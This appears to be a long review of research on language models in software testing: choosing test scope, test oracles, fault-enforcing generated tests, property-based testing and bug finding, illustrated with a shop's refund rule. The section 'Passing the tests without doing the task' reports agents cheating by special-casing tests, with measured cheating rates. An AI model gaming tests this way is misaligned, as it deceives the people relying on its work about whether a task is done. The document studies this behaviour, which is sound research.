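These benchmarks all have an answer key. Trinh and colleagues required every gap, including every contradiction, to have a single correct resolution. The simulated client in Li and colleagues' study works from a list of requirements that never changes. Researchers need fixed answers to score the agents, but companies often don't have them. A model could ask the head of customer service a good question about split orders and learn that nobody at the company has thought about it.

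Real clients in the original Upwork conversations seem less settled on what they want. About three in ten of the requirements missing from the initial request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may have forgotten to mention them earlier, but others may have worked out what they wanted only when they saw the software taking shape.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) gets closer to this problem because it tests whether agents can find deficiencies in a specification and improve it. An agent that was good at this could point out that the refund policy doesn't cover split orders, count how many customers had split orders last year and draft two versions of a rule. The shop would still have to decide what the rule should be, but the decision would be much easier.

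### What students delegate

*Large Language Models for Software Testing Education* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how people with little experience use models for different parts of testing. It draws on the prompts and test documents of 15 third-year students and on 337 valid replies to a survey of entrants in a national software testing competition.

When the students used a model to analyse what needed testing or to design test cases, they often left out context it needed. They did this less often when asking for test scripts. The most common problem there, at about a quarter of the total, was expecting a finished script from a single request instead of working towards it in steps. The survey respondents still found models more consistently useful for analysis and reports than for scripts, where opinions varied widely.

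This may be partly because a script that looks for a button in the wrong place usually crashes, whereas omissions from an analysis are as easy to overlook as omissions from a test plan. Yang and colleagues studied prompts and opinions and did not grade the scopes, so the students' satisfaction is weak evidence that the models chose well.

### The case for letting an agent choose

Augusto and colleagues predict in their 2025 roadmap that models will probably replace human testers in generating, running and validating tests, with testers prompting the model and checking its answers. They also expect agents to relieve testers of working out "when and what to retest" as software changes.

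Choosing what to retest is the part of scope that depends most on code, and an agent can trace which functions a change affects, so the prediction seems reasonable for that part. People keep more of the initial choice of what to test, because a tester who prompts a model to test payments has already decided that payments matter.

A more ambitious argument for agents is that they might choose a test scope better than engineers do in practice. An engineer with one afternoon to choose it will rely heavily on memory, and may give last month's outage too much weight. An agent with access to the company's tickets, incident reports and usage data could go through three years of them, count how often each feature failed and look up what earlier payment faults had cost. It might well arrive at a better figure than the engineer, who may never have seen the accounts. A fair test would compare the agent's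 scope with the one the hurried engineer would have written, and none of the studies above does this.

Company records contain little about new features, and they miss customers who left without complaining. Trinh and colleagues argue that some context will always stay in people's heads. "Always" may be too strong, since companies can write more down and agents can ask, but most companies today do have context that nobody has recorded. Adding more records does not always help. Augusto and colleagues cite research in which extra context made models less accurate, though it used older models.

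Expertise in the business may matter more than expertise in code when deciding what to test. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code and found that they generally decide what to build while the agent decides how. Users who knew the subject matter succeeded more often and recovered more easily from misunderstandings. This knowledge, not coding proficiency, made people more effective with the tool. If the same holds for testing, the head of customer service could improve the test scope for refunds more than another senior programmer would.

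### Accepting the risk that remains

If an agent spends the day testing payments and never gets to the export, someone at the shop has to accept the risk of leaving the export untested, as the product owner does in an agile team. The shop can delegate some of these decisions. For example, it might let the agent skip anything with an expected loss below $2,000, in which case whoever sets that limit accepts the smaller risks in advance. The agent would refer everything else to a person, chosen according to the rules on signing off risky changes.

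Such a limit depends on accurate cost estimates. An agent that priced a payment fault at $20,000 would calculate an expected loss of $400 and skip testing payments without referring the decision to anyone. The shop should have someone from the business supply or check the costs before it lets an agent decide what to leave out. It should also limit the total expected loss, because ten omissions at $1,500 each would all fall under the limit but add up to $15,000.

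## Can tests written by a model show that its code is right?

A passing test is evidence that a program works only if the test's expected result is correct. When a model writes the code and then the tests, it often takes the expected results from the code, so the tests pass whether or not the code is right. A model can do better if it works from another source, such as a written requirement, but in most studies so far it still misses more than half of the faults.

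### The oracle problem

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge a program's output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that identifies leap years. Someone checking the answer for 1900 has to know that it was not a leap year, although it is divisible by 4. That is easy to check, because the calendar rule is public and a model will have learned it in training. The refund deadline is harder to check, because only the shop can say when its 30 days start.

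Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a model wrote an oracle or acted as one, and identified what each verdict was based on. In 35 studies it was a written description of the intended behaviour. In 17 it was the code or its existing tests, and in another 17 whatever the model had learned in training. The rest relied on a person's criteria, another program or an earlier version. Just over half of the studies used no specification. Two tests that contain the same line can deserve different amounts of trust if one came from a requirement and the other from a guess.

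In the refund example, a coding agent that works out the expected result for day 33 from its own function will write "reject", and the test will pass. If no other test has reached the branch that rejects requests, the new test will also raise coverage. A manager reviewing the pull request will see a new test and better coverage, but no sign that the shop is about to refuse valid refunds.

### What happens when the model sees the code

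Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code misleads a model when it writes tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve small Python tasks, and for each task kept the faulty solution whose fault was hardest to expose. The models then wrote tests, sometimes from the task description alone and sometimes with the faulty code in view. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

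Giving the models the code as well as the description lowered fault detection for all five, by 9 to 18 percentage points. Detection with both was only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone. The researchers also imitated an ordinary coding session, in which a model writes a function and the user then asks for tests in the same conversation. Those tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the description alone.

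Even with better prompting, models that were shown the code detected faults less well than models given only a description. The researchers asked the models to reason step by step, to summarise the code first, and to check their own tests afterwards. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than showing the model the code.

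A detection rate of 25% is still low. The choice of hard faults explains some of that, and the models were mostly small and cheap. Another likely reason is that a model that misread the description when writing the code will sometimes misread it again when writing the tests. This can happen even in a fresh session, where the model can't see the faulty code. If the shop's help page says "30 days from purchase", a model that has never seen the function may still write "reject".

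Models do not always copy the code, however. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took 36 real Java bugs and the tests that had exposed them, deleted the expected results, and asked two older models, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, to fill them in. The prompt did not mention a bug. The models filled in the expected results correctly 54% of the time when shown the whole faulty class and 41% of the time when shown only the test's input. About half of the failures with the whole class were tests that did not compile.

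Seeing the faulty code helped the models in that study. One reason may be that they had no separate description of the program, so the code was their best clue to its purpose. For example, one faulty function was supposed to make an independent copy of an object. The code did something else, but the intended behavior was stated in the comment above it. The task was also easier because a developer had already found the input that triggered each bug. For the refund function, that would be like giving the model the day 33 request and asking only for the answer.

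### Planting faults in real projects

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines what happens to a bad test once it joins a large project, which is hard to learn from small programming tasks. The study covers three widely used Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. Its experiment simulates a developer who submits a faulty change, has a model write tests for it and accepts the tests without checking them.

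1. The researchers chose 145 pull requests that the projects had already merged, and treated the merged code as correct.
2. They planted small faults in and around the functions that each pull request had changed, such as a swapped comparison or an altered constant. This gave them 60,780 faulty versions with one fault each.
3. They ran the project's own tests and discarded every version that failed. The faults that remained were ones the project could have merged without noticing.
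4. Some planted changes make no difference to what a program does. To remove these, a model compared the original function with the altered one and had up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. The researchers kept the 17,538 faults for which it succeeded.
5. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to make the test pass on the faulty code. It never saw the correct version.
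6. The researchers ran each finished test on both the faulty and the correct code, and sorted it by the two results.

The table shows the four possible outcomes, with an example of each for an order whose parcel arrived on day 6. The last column gives the range across the three projects.

| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Refund example | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | Day 33, expects "accept" | 2.4–4.8% |
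| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | Day 33, expects "reject" | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | Day 20, expects "accept" | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | Day 40, expects "accept" | 15.9–37.0% |

Every project had between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for each fault-revealing one. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. Some of these tests should have looked odd to a careful reader. For example, one fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and the model wrote a test asserting that it should.

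The 8% to 17% applies only to changes that already contain a fault the project's own tests miss, not to all model-written tests. If the code is correct, a test that records what it does is a useful regression test. How many fault-enforcing tests a real project ends up with therefore depends on how many faulty changes it merges, which the study does not measure.

### The rule that only passing tests count

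The procedure explains part of the gap between fault-revealing and fault-enforcing tests. Tools that generate regression tests usually accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and they repair or discard the rest. A test that reveals a fault in the current code has to fail, so these tools can't accept it. Charoosaei and colleagues found fault-revealing tests only because they kept those that were still failing after the sixth turn. Some of the fault-enforcing tests may have been correct until the model changed the expected result to make them pass.

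The researchers recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code. This seems right, but developers would have to investigate many false alarms. Most of the failing tests in the study were invalid, and a developer who checked them all would have found one real fault for every seven to nine tests. Every change in the study contained a fault, so in a project where most changes are fine, the developer would check many more false alarms for each real fault.

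The study also used artificial faults, many of them cruder than real ones. Counting from the wrong date is a misunderstanding that produces sensible-looking code. A model may be more likely to accept such a mistake than a reversed condition, in which case the study understates the problem. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might notice more faults. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that stronger models could instead make the problem worse by being better at following the instruction to produce a passing test. They did not test either possibility.

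### How long the bad tests last

The researchers followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests to see whether further work would expose them, putting each test's fault back into every new version of the code. At the end, 83% to 91% still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven came to detect their fault, all in pandas.

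Few were likely to disappear, because a test keeps its expected result until someone edits it, and nobody in the simulation was reviewing tests. The faults also existed only in the experiment, so no users could complain about them. At the shop, customers with late parcels would complain, and someone would eventually correct the function. The fault-enforcing test would then fail, and the developer would have to work out whether the correction had broken something or the test had been wrong.

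In a final simulation, which the researchers describe as deliberately adverse, they let faults build up in the same code by adding up to one fault, along with the test that enforced it, at each later pull request. By the end, the code contained between 10 and 13 faults on average. Generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them, while the projects' own tests caught 14% to 30%. The second range is a minimum because it excludes faults that made a developer's test fail only when all the faults were present together. Counting these would raise it to between 34% and 57%. The researchers had also selected faults that the projects' tests missed at the start, which partly explains the low detection rate.

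### Expected results from requirements

If the code is a poor source of expected results, a model can work from a description of what the software should do. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real bugs from one Java project. For each bug, they studied the developers' fix, wrote a plain-language requirement for the correct behaviour, and gave it to five models without the code or any examples. The models' oracles agreed with the researchers' handwritten one in 66% of test cases for the weakest model, Mistral-7B, and 89% for the strongest, DeepSeek-V3. Four of the five models agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's actual behaviour.

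These figures are much better than those for tests written from code, but the researchers wrote each requirement after seeing the fix, so they knew which detail mattered. Teams rarely have that advantage. For the refund function, someone who had seen the fix would be sure to say that the 30 days start at delivery, but a requirement written before anyone noticed the fault might well say only "30 days".

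The results were weaker when the models worked from ordinary task descriptions. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues collected 6,066 hard-to-expose faults in model-written programs, then had models write tests for them. The tests triggered roughly a third of the faults, meaning that the faulty program gave a different output from a correct one. But they detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because their expected results were wrong or too weak to show the difference.

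The researchers next removed the expected results from the tests that had triggered a fault and asked the models to write new expected results from the task description, without seeing the code. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, GPT-5-mini's detection rate rose from 1% to 28.6%.

The improvement appears only in sets of tests that the researchers selected by mutation testing. In sets selected by coverage, the detection rates before and after are almost identical. Hamidi and colleagues say this is because new expected results leave the test inputs unchanged, but that is also true of the sets selected by mutation testing, so it does not explain the difference. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

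The starting rate was very low, but Konstantinou and colleagues found 14% with the same five models and the same basic test generator. The two studies selected their faults differently. Konstantinou and colleagues also modified the generator to repair only tests that failed to compile, while Hamidi and colleagues used its default settings. The same research group at the University of Luxembourg produced both of these studies and the one on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, so the three studies' findings are not fully independent.

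A model can also write a test that demands more than the requirement does. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a sorting test that expects items with equal keys in a particular order, which may be a condition that nobody stated. If the shop wants its refund requests sorted by date and two arrive on the same day, either order is correct, and a test that accepts only one will reject a working program that produces the other.

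### Expected results from another program

A team can also get a test's expected output by running a program it already trusts, instead of asking the model, which often gets the answer wrong. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) took a set of 114 programming-contest problems and looked at inputs for which three programs accepted by the contest site gave the same output. A 7-billion-parameter model predicted that output 28% of the time, and a newer 9-billion-parameter model 50%. Both models are small, so current leading models would probably do better.

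Running one accepted program always gives an answer, but the answer may be meaningless because generated inputs sometimes break the rules of the problem, for instance by using a number outside the permitted range. If the accepted program and a faulty program print different answers for such an input, the test still counts as having detected a fault. For the refund function, such an input might be a parcel that arrives before the customer orders it. Two versions of the function could easily give different results for that order, and the difference would not show whether either version follows the refund policy.

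Liang and colleagues tested a method that creates extra test inputs by altering existing ones. When they used a single accepted program to judge the method on the 114 problems, it seemed to raise fault detection by about 12 percentage points. The gain fell to about 2 points after they removed every test on which the other accepted programs failed or disagreed. Two doctoral students then examined a sample of 300 removed inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. From this sample, the researchers estimated that both students would judge about 94% of the removed inputs invalid and about 4% valid, so the check also discards a few good tests.

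Few companies have three independent programs that do the same job. The shop might have an older version of its refund function, but if that version also counted from the order date, comparing the two would not reveal the mistake. A model could write several new versions for comparison, but Mughal and Bilal consider this the weakest form of the method, since versions from the same model are less independent than programs by different people.

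### Coverage and mutation testing

Teams often judge a set of tests by its coverage, which measures what code ran but not whether a test checked anything. If the shop deleted every expected result from its refund tests, their coverage would stay the same. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the description and tests written after the faulty code both covered 95% to 99% of lines, but those written from the description detected far more faults. In the three Python projects, between 41% and 70% of the generated tests were weak, meaning they ran the changed code without detecting the fault in it.

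Mutation testing is more demanding than coverage, because it plants small faults in the code and counts how many of them make a test fail. If a mutation tool changes the 30 in the refund function to 31, the day 20 and day 40 tests still pass. The team now knows that no test checks the deadline closely, even though coverage is complete.

To catch this planted fault, the shop needs a test with a request on day 31. If the parcel arrived on day 6, the shop should accept that request under its refund policy. A tester who takes the expected result from the policy will see the test fail on the original code and find the real fault. A model that takes the expected result from the code will write "reject". Its test will catch the planted fault and raise the mutation score, but it will also fail if someone fixes the real fault. Mutation testing treats the current code as correct, so it can show that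 a test is sensitive to changes but not that its expected result is right.

According to the earlier research that Hamidi and colleagues review, mutation testing has been a better guide to fault detection than coverage in code that people wrote. Their own results for model-written code are much less favourable. They selected tests until each set matched the score of the whole collection on one of three measures:

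| Measure used to select tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 1–2% |
| Mutation testing | 32.2% | 1–2% |

These averages do not show the marginal advantage that Hamidi and colleagues claim for mutation testing, although it did do best on the largest of their four benchmarks. The researchers suggest that models make different mistakes from people, so the small faults that mutation tools plant may not represent models' mistakes well. Wrong expected results are probably a bigger problem, because no way of selecting tests can make up for them. Mutation testing is still a better check than coverage of whether tests detect faults, but the shop should not treat a high mutation score as evidence that its refund rule is right.

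### Which methods depend on a human statement of intent?

The refund request on day 33 shows how far each source of expected results depends on someone having said what the software should do.

| Source of the expected result | Verdict on day 33 | Human statement of intent |
|---|---|---|
| The function itself | Reject | None |
| The written refund policy | Accept, if it says "delivery" | The policy |
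| An older version of the function | Whatever that version did | Only if someone checked that version against the policy |
| Several programs by different people | Accept, if they read the policy correctly | The policy they all worked from |
| The model's general knowledge of shops | Could be either | None from this shop |

Mutation testing is not in the table because it does not supply expected results. Any tester or model can recognize some faults, such as a crash on the refund page, without the shop specifying the correct result. But the refund function never crashes, and both possible answers look normal, so the shop has to specify which is correct.

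A person may need to write only one sentence. Specifying that the 30 days start at delivery would settle the expected result for every request in the six days of disagreement. A model could then use that sentence to write hundreds of tests, including combinations of dates that testers would find too tedious to try.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can pass a correct test without doing the work. An agent that fails the day 33 test could add a line accepting that particular order and leave the rule unchanged. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)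 lists more of the tracker's results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

What the agent knows about the tests may matter too. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The shop could catch the special case for the day 33 order by using a test the agent has not seen to try another late parcel.

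## Can models find failures that nobody thought to list?

Better expected results only help with failures that someone has thought of. Bach and Bolton's case for human testers rests largely on failure modes (ways a system can go wrong) that nobody has listed. Models now find many of these, including some that people had missed for years. How well they do depends a lot on how a failure can be recognised. A machine can try millions of inputs overnight, but it won't find failures without a way to tell a bad result from a good one.

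| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or memory error | The program stops, or reads memory it shouldn't | The refund page crashes when a name contains an emoji |
| Broken general law | A rule that should hold for every input fails for one | A saved refund request has a different date when someone reopens it |
| Rare ordering of events | The result is wrong only when events happen in an unlucky order | A customer and a support agent start the same refund at the same instant, and the shop pays twice |
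| Breach of an unstated expectation | A user would object, though no document forbids it | The refund form loses everything the customer typed when they go back to look up the order number |
| Harm from how people use the system | Someone suffers although every part works as designed | Staff have a daily target for closed requests, and rejecting one is quicker than checking it |

The kinds overlap. The fault in the refund function breaks a law if the shop has written that the 30 days start at delivery, but breaches an expectation if it has written only "30 days".

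### Crashes and security flaws

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It requires no information about what the program is for, because anyone can recognise a crash. Engineers used it long before language models.

Models have made the most visible difference in the search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Many vulnerabilities break a rule that every owner wants, such as keeping strangers from reading customers' data, even when they don't cause a crash, so the finder rarely has to ask what the software was supposed to do.

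In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on what followed. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks.

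Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability among its findings, which gives some support to the claim about human creativity. But people rarely discover new classes either, and a company has little reason to care whether a vulnerability in its software is of a new kind.

The results for curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, were much more modest. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The programmers who maintain curl had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that a surge in spending may explain part of the recorded increase. These conclusions matter for judging Mythos Preview, but matter less for whether finding vulnerabilities requires people, because models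 found them in either case.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In April, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that a researcher counted only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months of the programme, despite thousands of reports. The security company Trail of Bits publicly lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases and 466 merged fixes from its own AI-assisted project.

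Someone also has to work out which reports are real. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a benchmark that mixes real vulnerabilities with safe code that only looks risky. Tests on it produced many false positives.

A proof can go further than a search because it covers every input, including those nobody would have tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). But each proof covers only the property it states. Even if the shop proved that its refund function never reads memory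 it shouldn't, the function would still count from the wrong date.

### General laws

A property-based test checks a rule on many generated inputs, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each one. A typical rule is that saving data and loading it again returns the same data.

The shop could write a rule that two refund requests made on the same day, for parcels delivered on the same day, should get the same answer. A tool would then generate thousands of pairs of orders. Eventually it would try one order from day 0 and one from day 4, both delivered on day 6, with both refund requests on day 33. The faulty function counts 33 days for the first order and 29 for the second, so it rejects the first request and accepts the second. The test fails, although nobody had thought about slow parcels.

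But whoever wrote the rule had to know that only the delivery date counts. A model that relied on the help page, which says "purchase", might write a rule about two orders placed on the same day, and the faulty function would always satisfy it.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent work out for itself which rules to test. It read a piece of Python code and its documentation, proposed rules that the code appeared meant to follow, wrote and ran tests, and reconsidered each failure before reporting a bug. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 reports on 100 Python packages, at $5.56 per report.

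The researchers had the model score all the reports, then reviewed a sample of 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% of these valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. With a better scoring scheme, 18 of the 21 reports with the highest score were valid. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports (kappa 0.31), which suggests people also find it hard to tell a bug from a design choice in someone else's code.

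One rule was that a function for calculating Easter should return a Sunday. The function returned other days for some years in the Julian calendar, and the agent reported a bug. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendars differ, though they agreed that it was confusing. The agent also found a clear bug in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, which sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has none. NumPy's maintainers merged a fix.

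*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on ten harder programs with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The programs included compilers, databases and OpenSSH, which provides secure remote access to computers. The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet decided on the other 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, too late for the model to have learned of them in training. The other 65 were new.

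Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. In the other 156, the program carried on and gave a wrong result, which a fuzzer that checks for crashes would miss. For example, a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned nothing at all when given an empty text, instead of returning the empty text. The researchers reproduced each bug before reporting it, so these bugs are stronger evidence of discovery than the 27% of new test cases at Mozilla, which engineers only read.

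However, the rejection rate was low in large part because the failures were checked before they were reported. Two of the researchers classified a random sample of 30 raw test failures from a related run and found only nine real bugs. For the bug reports, a model first filtered out failures it classified as false, and the researchers then read and reproduced every candidate they reported.

Most of the rules also came from people. The rule came from documentation for 78% of the tests and from code for another 14%. The agent's strength was reading documentation closely and testing its claims on far more inputs than a person would have the patience to try.

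The model could be inventive about how to check a rule. The scheduling program cronie reads a file in which each line is either a setting or a job, but its output does not show how it read a given line. It accepts at most 1,000 settings, so one test filled a file with 1,000 settings and added the line in question. Cronie would report an error if it read the line as a setting and accept the file if it read the line as a job.

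Specialised fuzzers were still better at provoking crashes. On two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent found four, with no overlap. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the fuzzer supplying inputs and the model supplying rules.

### How much does knowing the rule help?

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules, usually without a crash. The company tested whether its models could rediscover 21 known bugs of this kind in a database, an image library and two compression tools. In one condition, the model received only the source code. In the other, the researchers also told it the rule that the code broke. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results for Claude Mythos 5:

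| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model reasons through an informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 |

When reviewing code, the model missed ten bugs without the rule and only one with it, so most of its misses came from not knowing what the code should do. Models are quickly getting better at working that out from the code. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

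The researchers counted a bug as found if any of up to 3,000 inputs exposed it, so some may have been found by luck. But they also found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler, which the models can't have memorised.

The rules in these programs are fairly easy to guess. Anyone who has used a compression tool expects to get the original file back. A refund policy is more arbitrary, so the same model would probably do worse on the shop's code unless it had the policy.

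### Rare orderings of events

Suppose a refund takes three steps: check that nobody has refunded the order already, pay the customer, and record the payment. If a customer and a support agent start the same refund at almost the same time, the six steps can happen in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 sequences. Only two are safe, because one refund finishes before the other begins. In the other 18, both refunds pass the check before either payment is recorded, so the shop pays twice. A tester working alone will almost never see this, because the second refund has to start within a fraction of a second of the first.

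An experienced engineer who knows this pattern can prevent it with a lock, which makes one process wait for the other, without counting the possible orders. Counting them becomes impractical in larger systems. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three in more than five trillion. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) gives the real example of Paxos, a protocol that computers use to agree on a value. A single round between three machines can happen in over 90,000 orders, before allowing for lost or repeated messages.

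Brooker is a vice president at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, where rare errors are a daily problem. An error with a one-in-a-million chance happened there a few times a second in 2015 and happens thousands of times a second now. Brooker's article introduces Project C2, a service that combines language models with automated reasoning, the use of mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements about a system. It works in steps:

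1. A model reads the code and its documentation and works out what the system is meant to do.
2. The service tries to prove that the code does this, using tools such as Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. A proof can cover millions or billions of cases without running each one.
3. If the proof fails, either the code has a bug or the model has misunderstood the intention, in which case it revises its description.
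4. For a suspected bug, the service writes a test that reproduces the problem in the real program.
5. It assesses how severe the bug is, then develops and tests a fix.

AWS says it has found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects this way. *AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes some of them. In a widely used database, a failed attempt to save data to disk set an error flag, but a background process could clear the flag before the data was safe. New writes would then continue, and a restart could lose the earlier data. In another system, a server that had lost its role as leader kept acting on outdated information, so a company that meant to run one payment processor could end up running two and charge customers twice.

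AWS reported these results about its own product. KBY Technologies' *AWS Project C2 Claims 800 Bugs Found in 22 Open Source Projects* points out that the company has not named the projects, said how many of the bugs maintainers have confirmed, or published a false-positive rate. AWS also claims that the service finds bugs the most advanced models miss on their own, but nobody outside the company seems to have tested this.

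The third step carries a risk similar to that of fault-enforcing tests. If the model wrongly treats its description of the intention as the error, it may revise the description until it matches the bug, and the proof will then succeed. This is unlikely for rules such as "never pay the same refund twice", which can be understood without inside knowledge of the shop.

Even before language models, there was reason to doubt that people find these failures through creativity. The AWS Security Blog describes a bug in the storage service S3, which has more than 300 interacting parts. Developers could not think through the possible combinations, even when they had evidence that the bug existed and ideas about its cause. A formal specification exposed the bug and let them prove there were no others of its type. Language models have reduced the need for specialists for this work, and AWS says Project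 C2's users need no expertise in automated reasoning.

People can still choose where to search. Brooker reports that the bugs cluster in code that handles errors and failures, which seldom runs in ordinary use. A tester with only one day might therefore do well to test that code, for example by disconnecting the payment provider halfway through a refund.

### Expectations that nobody wrote down

Exploratory testing is supposed to be good at finding behavior that violates unstated expectations, because a person using the product can notice that something feels wrong. *Evaluating the Impact of a Multi-Agent AI Assistant on Human Creativity* (Cai, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, studied whether an AI assistant makes testers more creative. The assistant, WICKED, has one agent that challenges the tester's assumptions and another that brainstorms.

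Ten people each wrote tests for a to-do list program and a shopping cart program, spending 15 minutes on each and using WICKED for one of the two. Cai then planted four faults in each program and ran the tests to see which faults they caught.

| | Testers with WICKED | Faults caught per tester | Testers without it | Faults caught per tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list | 3 | 0.7 of 4 | 7 | 1.0 of 4 |
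| Shopping cart | 7 | 1.7 of 4 | 3 | 1.3 of 4 |

One fault appeared only when several people used the cart at the same time. Five of the seven testers with the WICKED assistant caught the fault, and none of the three without the assistant did. One tester using the assistant proposed having several customers try to buy the last extra-small item. Earlier, without the assistant, the same tester's ideas for the to-do list had been about pressing Enter repeatedly.

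The difference could easily be chance. If the assistant had no effect and five of the ten testers were going to catch the fault anyway, all three unassisted testers would miss it one time in twelve. The groups also differed in experience. The three who tested the cart without the assistant each had less than a year of software engineering experience, while three of the seven with the assistant had at least a year.

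WICKED did not reliably make people more creative by the thesis's other measures. Six of the ten testers wrote fewer tests with it, partly because it was slow to respond. A model rated seven testers' tests as more novel when they used WICKED, but six of the seven had used it on the shopping cart, which offers more opportunities for unusual ideas. One tester said, "I felt more creative trying things out by myself".

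The study is weak evidence about experienced testers, because seven of the ten participants had never done exploratory testing. It also measured foresight more than exploration, because the faults were not in the programs while people were using them, so nobody could notice something odd and investigate it. A better test would give experienced testers and a current agent the same faulty product for an afternoon, then ask real users which of the reported problems bother them.

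There are some clues about how well agents would do. In the benchmark by Kong and colleagues, agents' checklists missed about half of the unstated constraints, though the agents wrote them before using the applications. The Easter report shows the opposite error, in which an agent expects something the maintainers never promised, in this case a Sunday. Some users probably expected a Sunday too, so an agent with wide general knowledge may be a fair stand-in for an ordinary user, even when it is wrong about the specification.

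### Harm from ordinary use

Safety engineers have methods for anticipating harm. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with who controls what. For each action, the team asks what happens if nobody takes it, if someone takes it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long.

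STPA fits software well because, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, most accidents in complex systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. In the shop, for example, the refund page works, staff meet their daily target, and managers see requests closing on time, but customers with valid claims lose their money. An FMEA that looked only for broken components would probably miss this. An STPA team examining the action "reject a request" would ask when a rejection causes harm and what information the person rejecting the request has.

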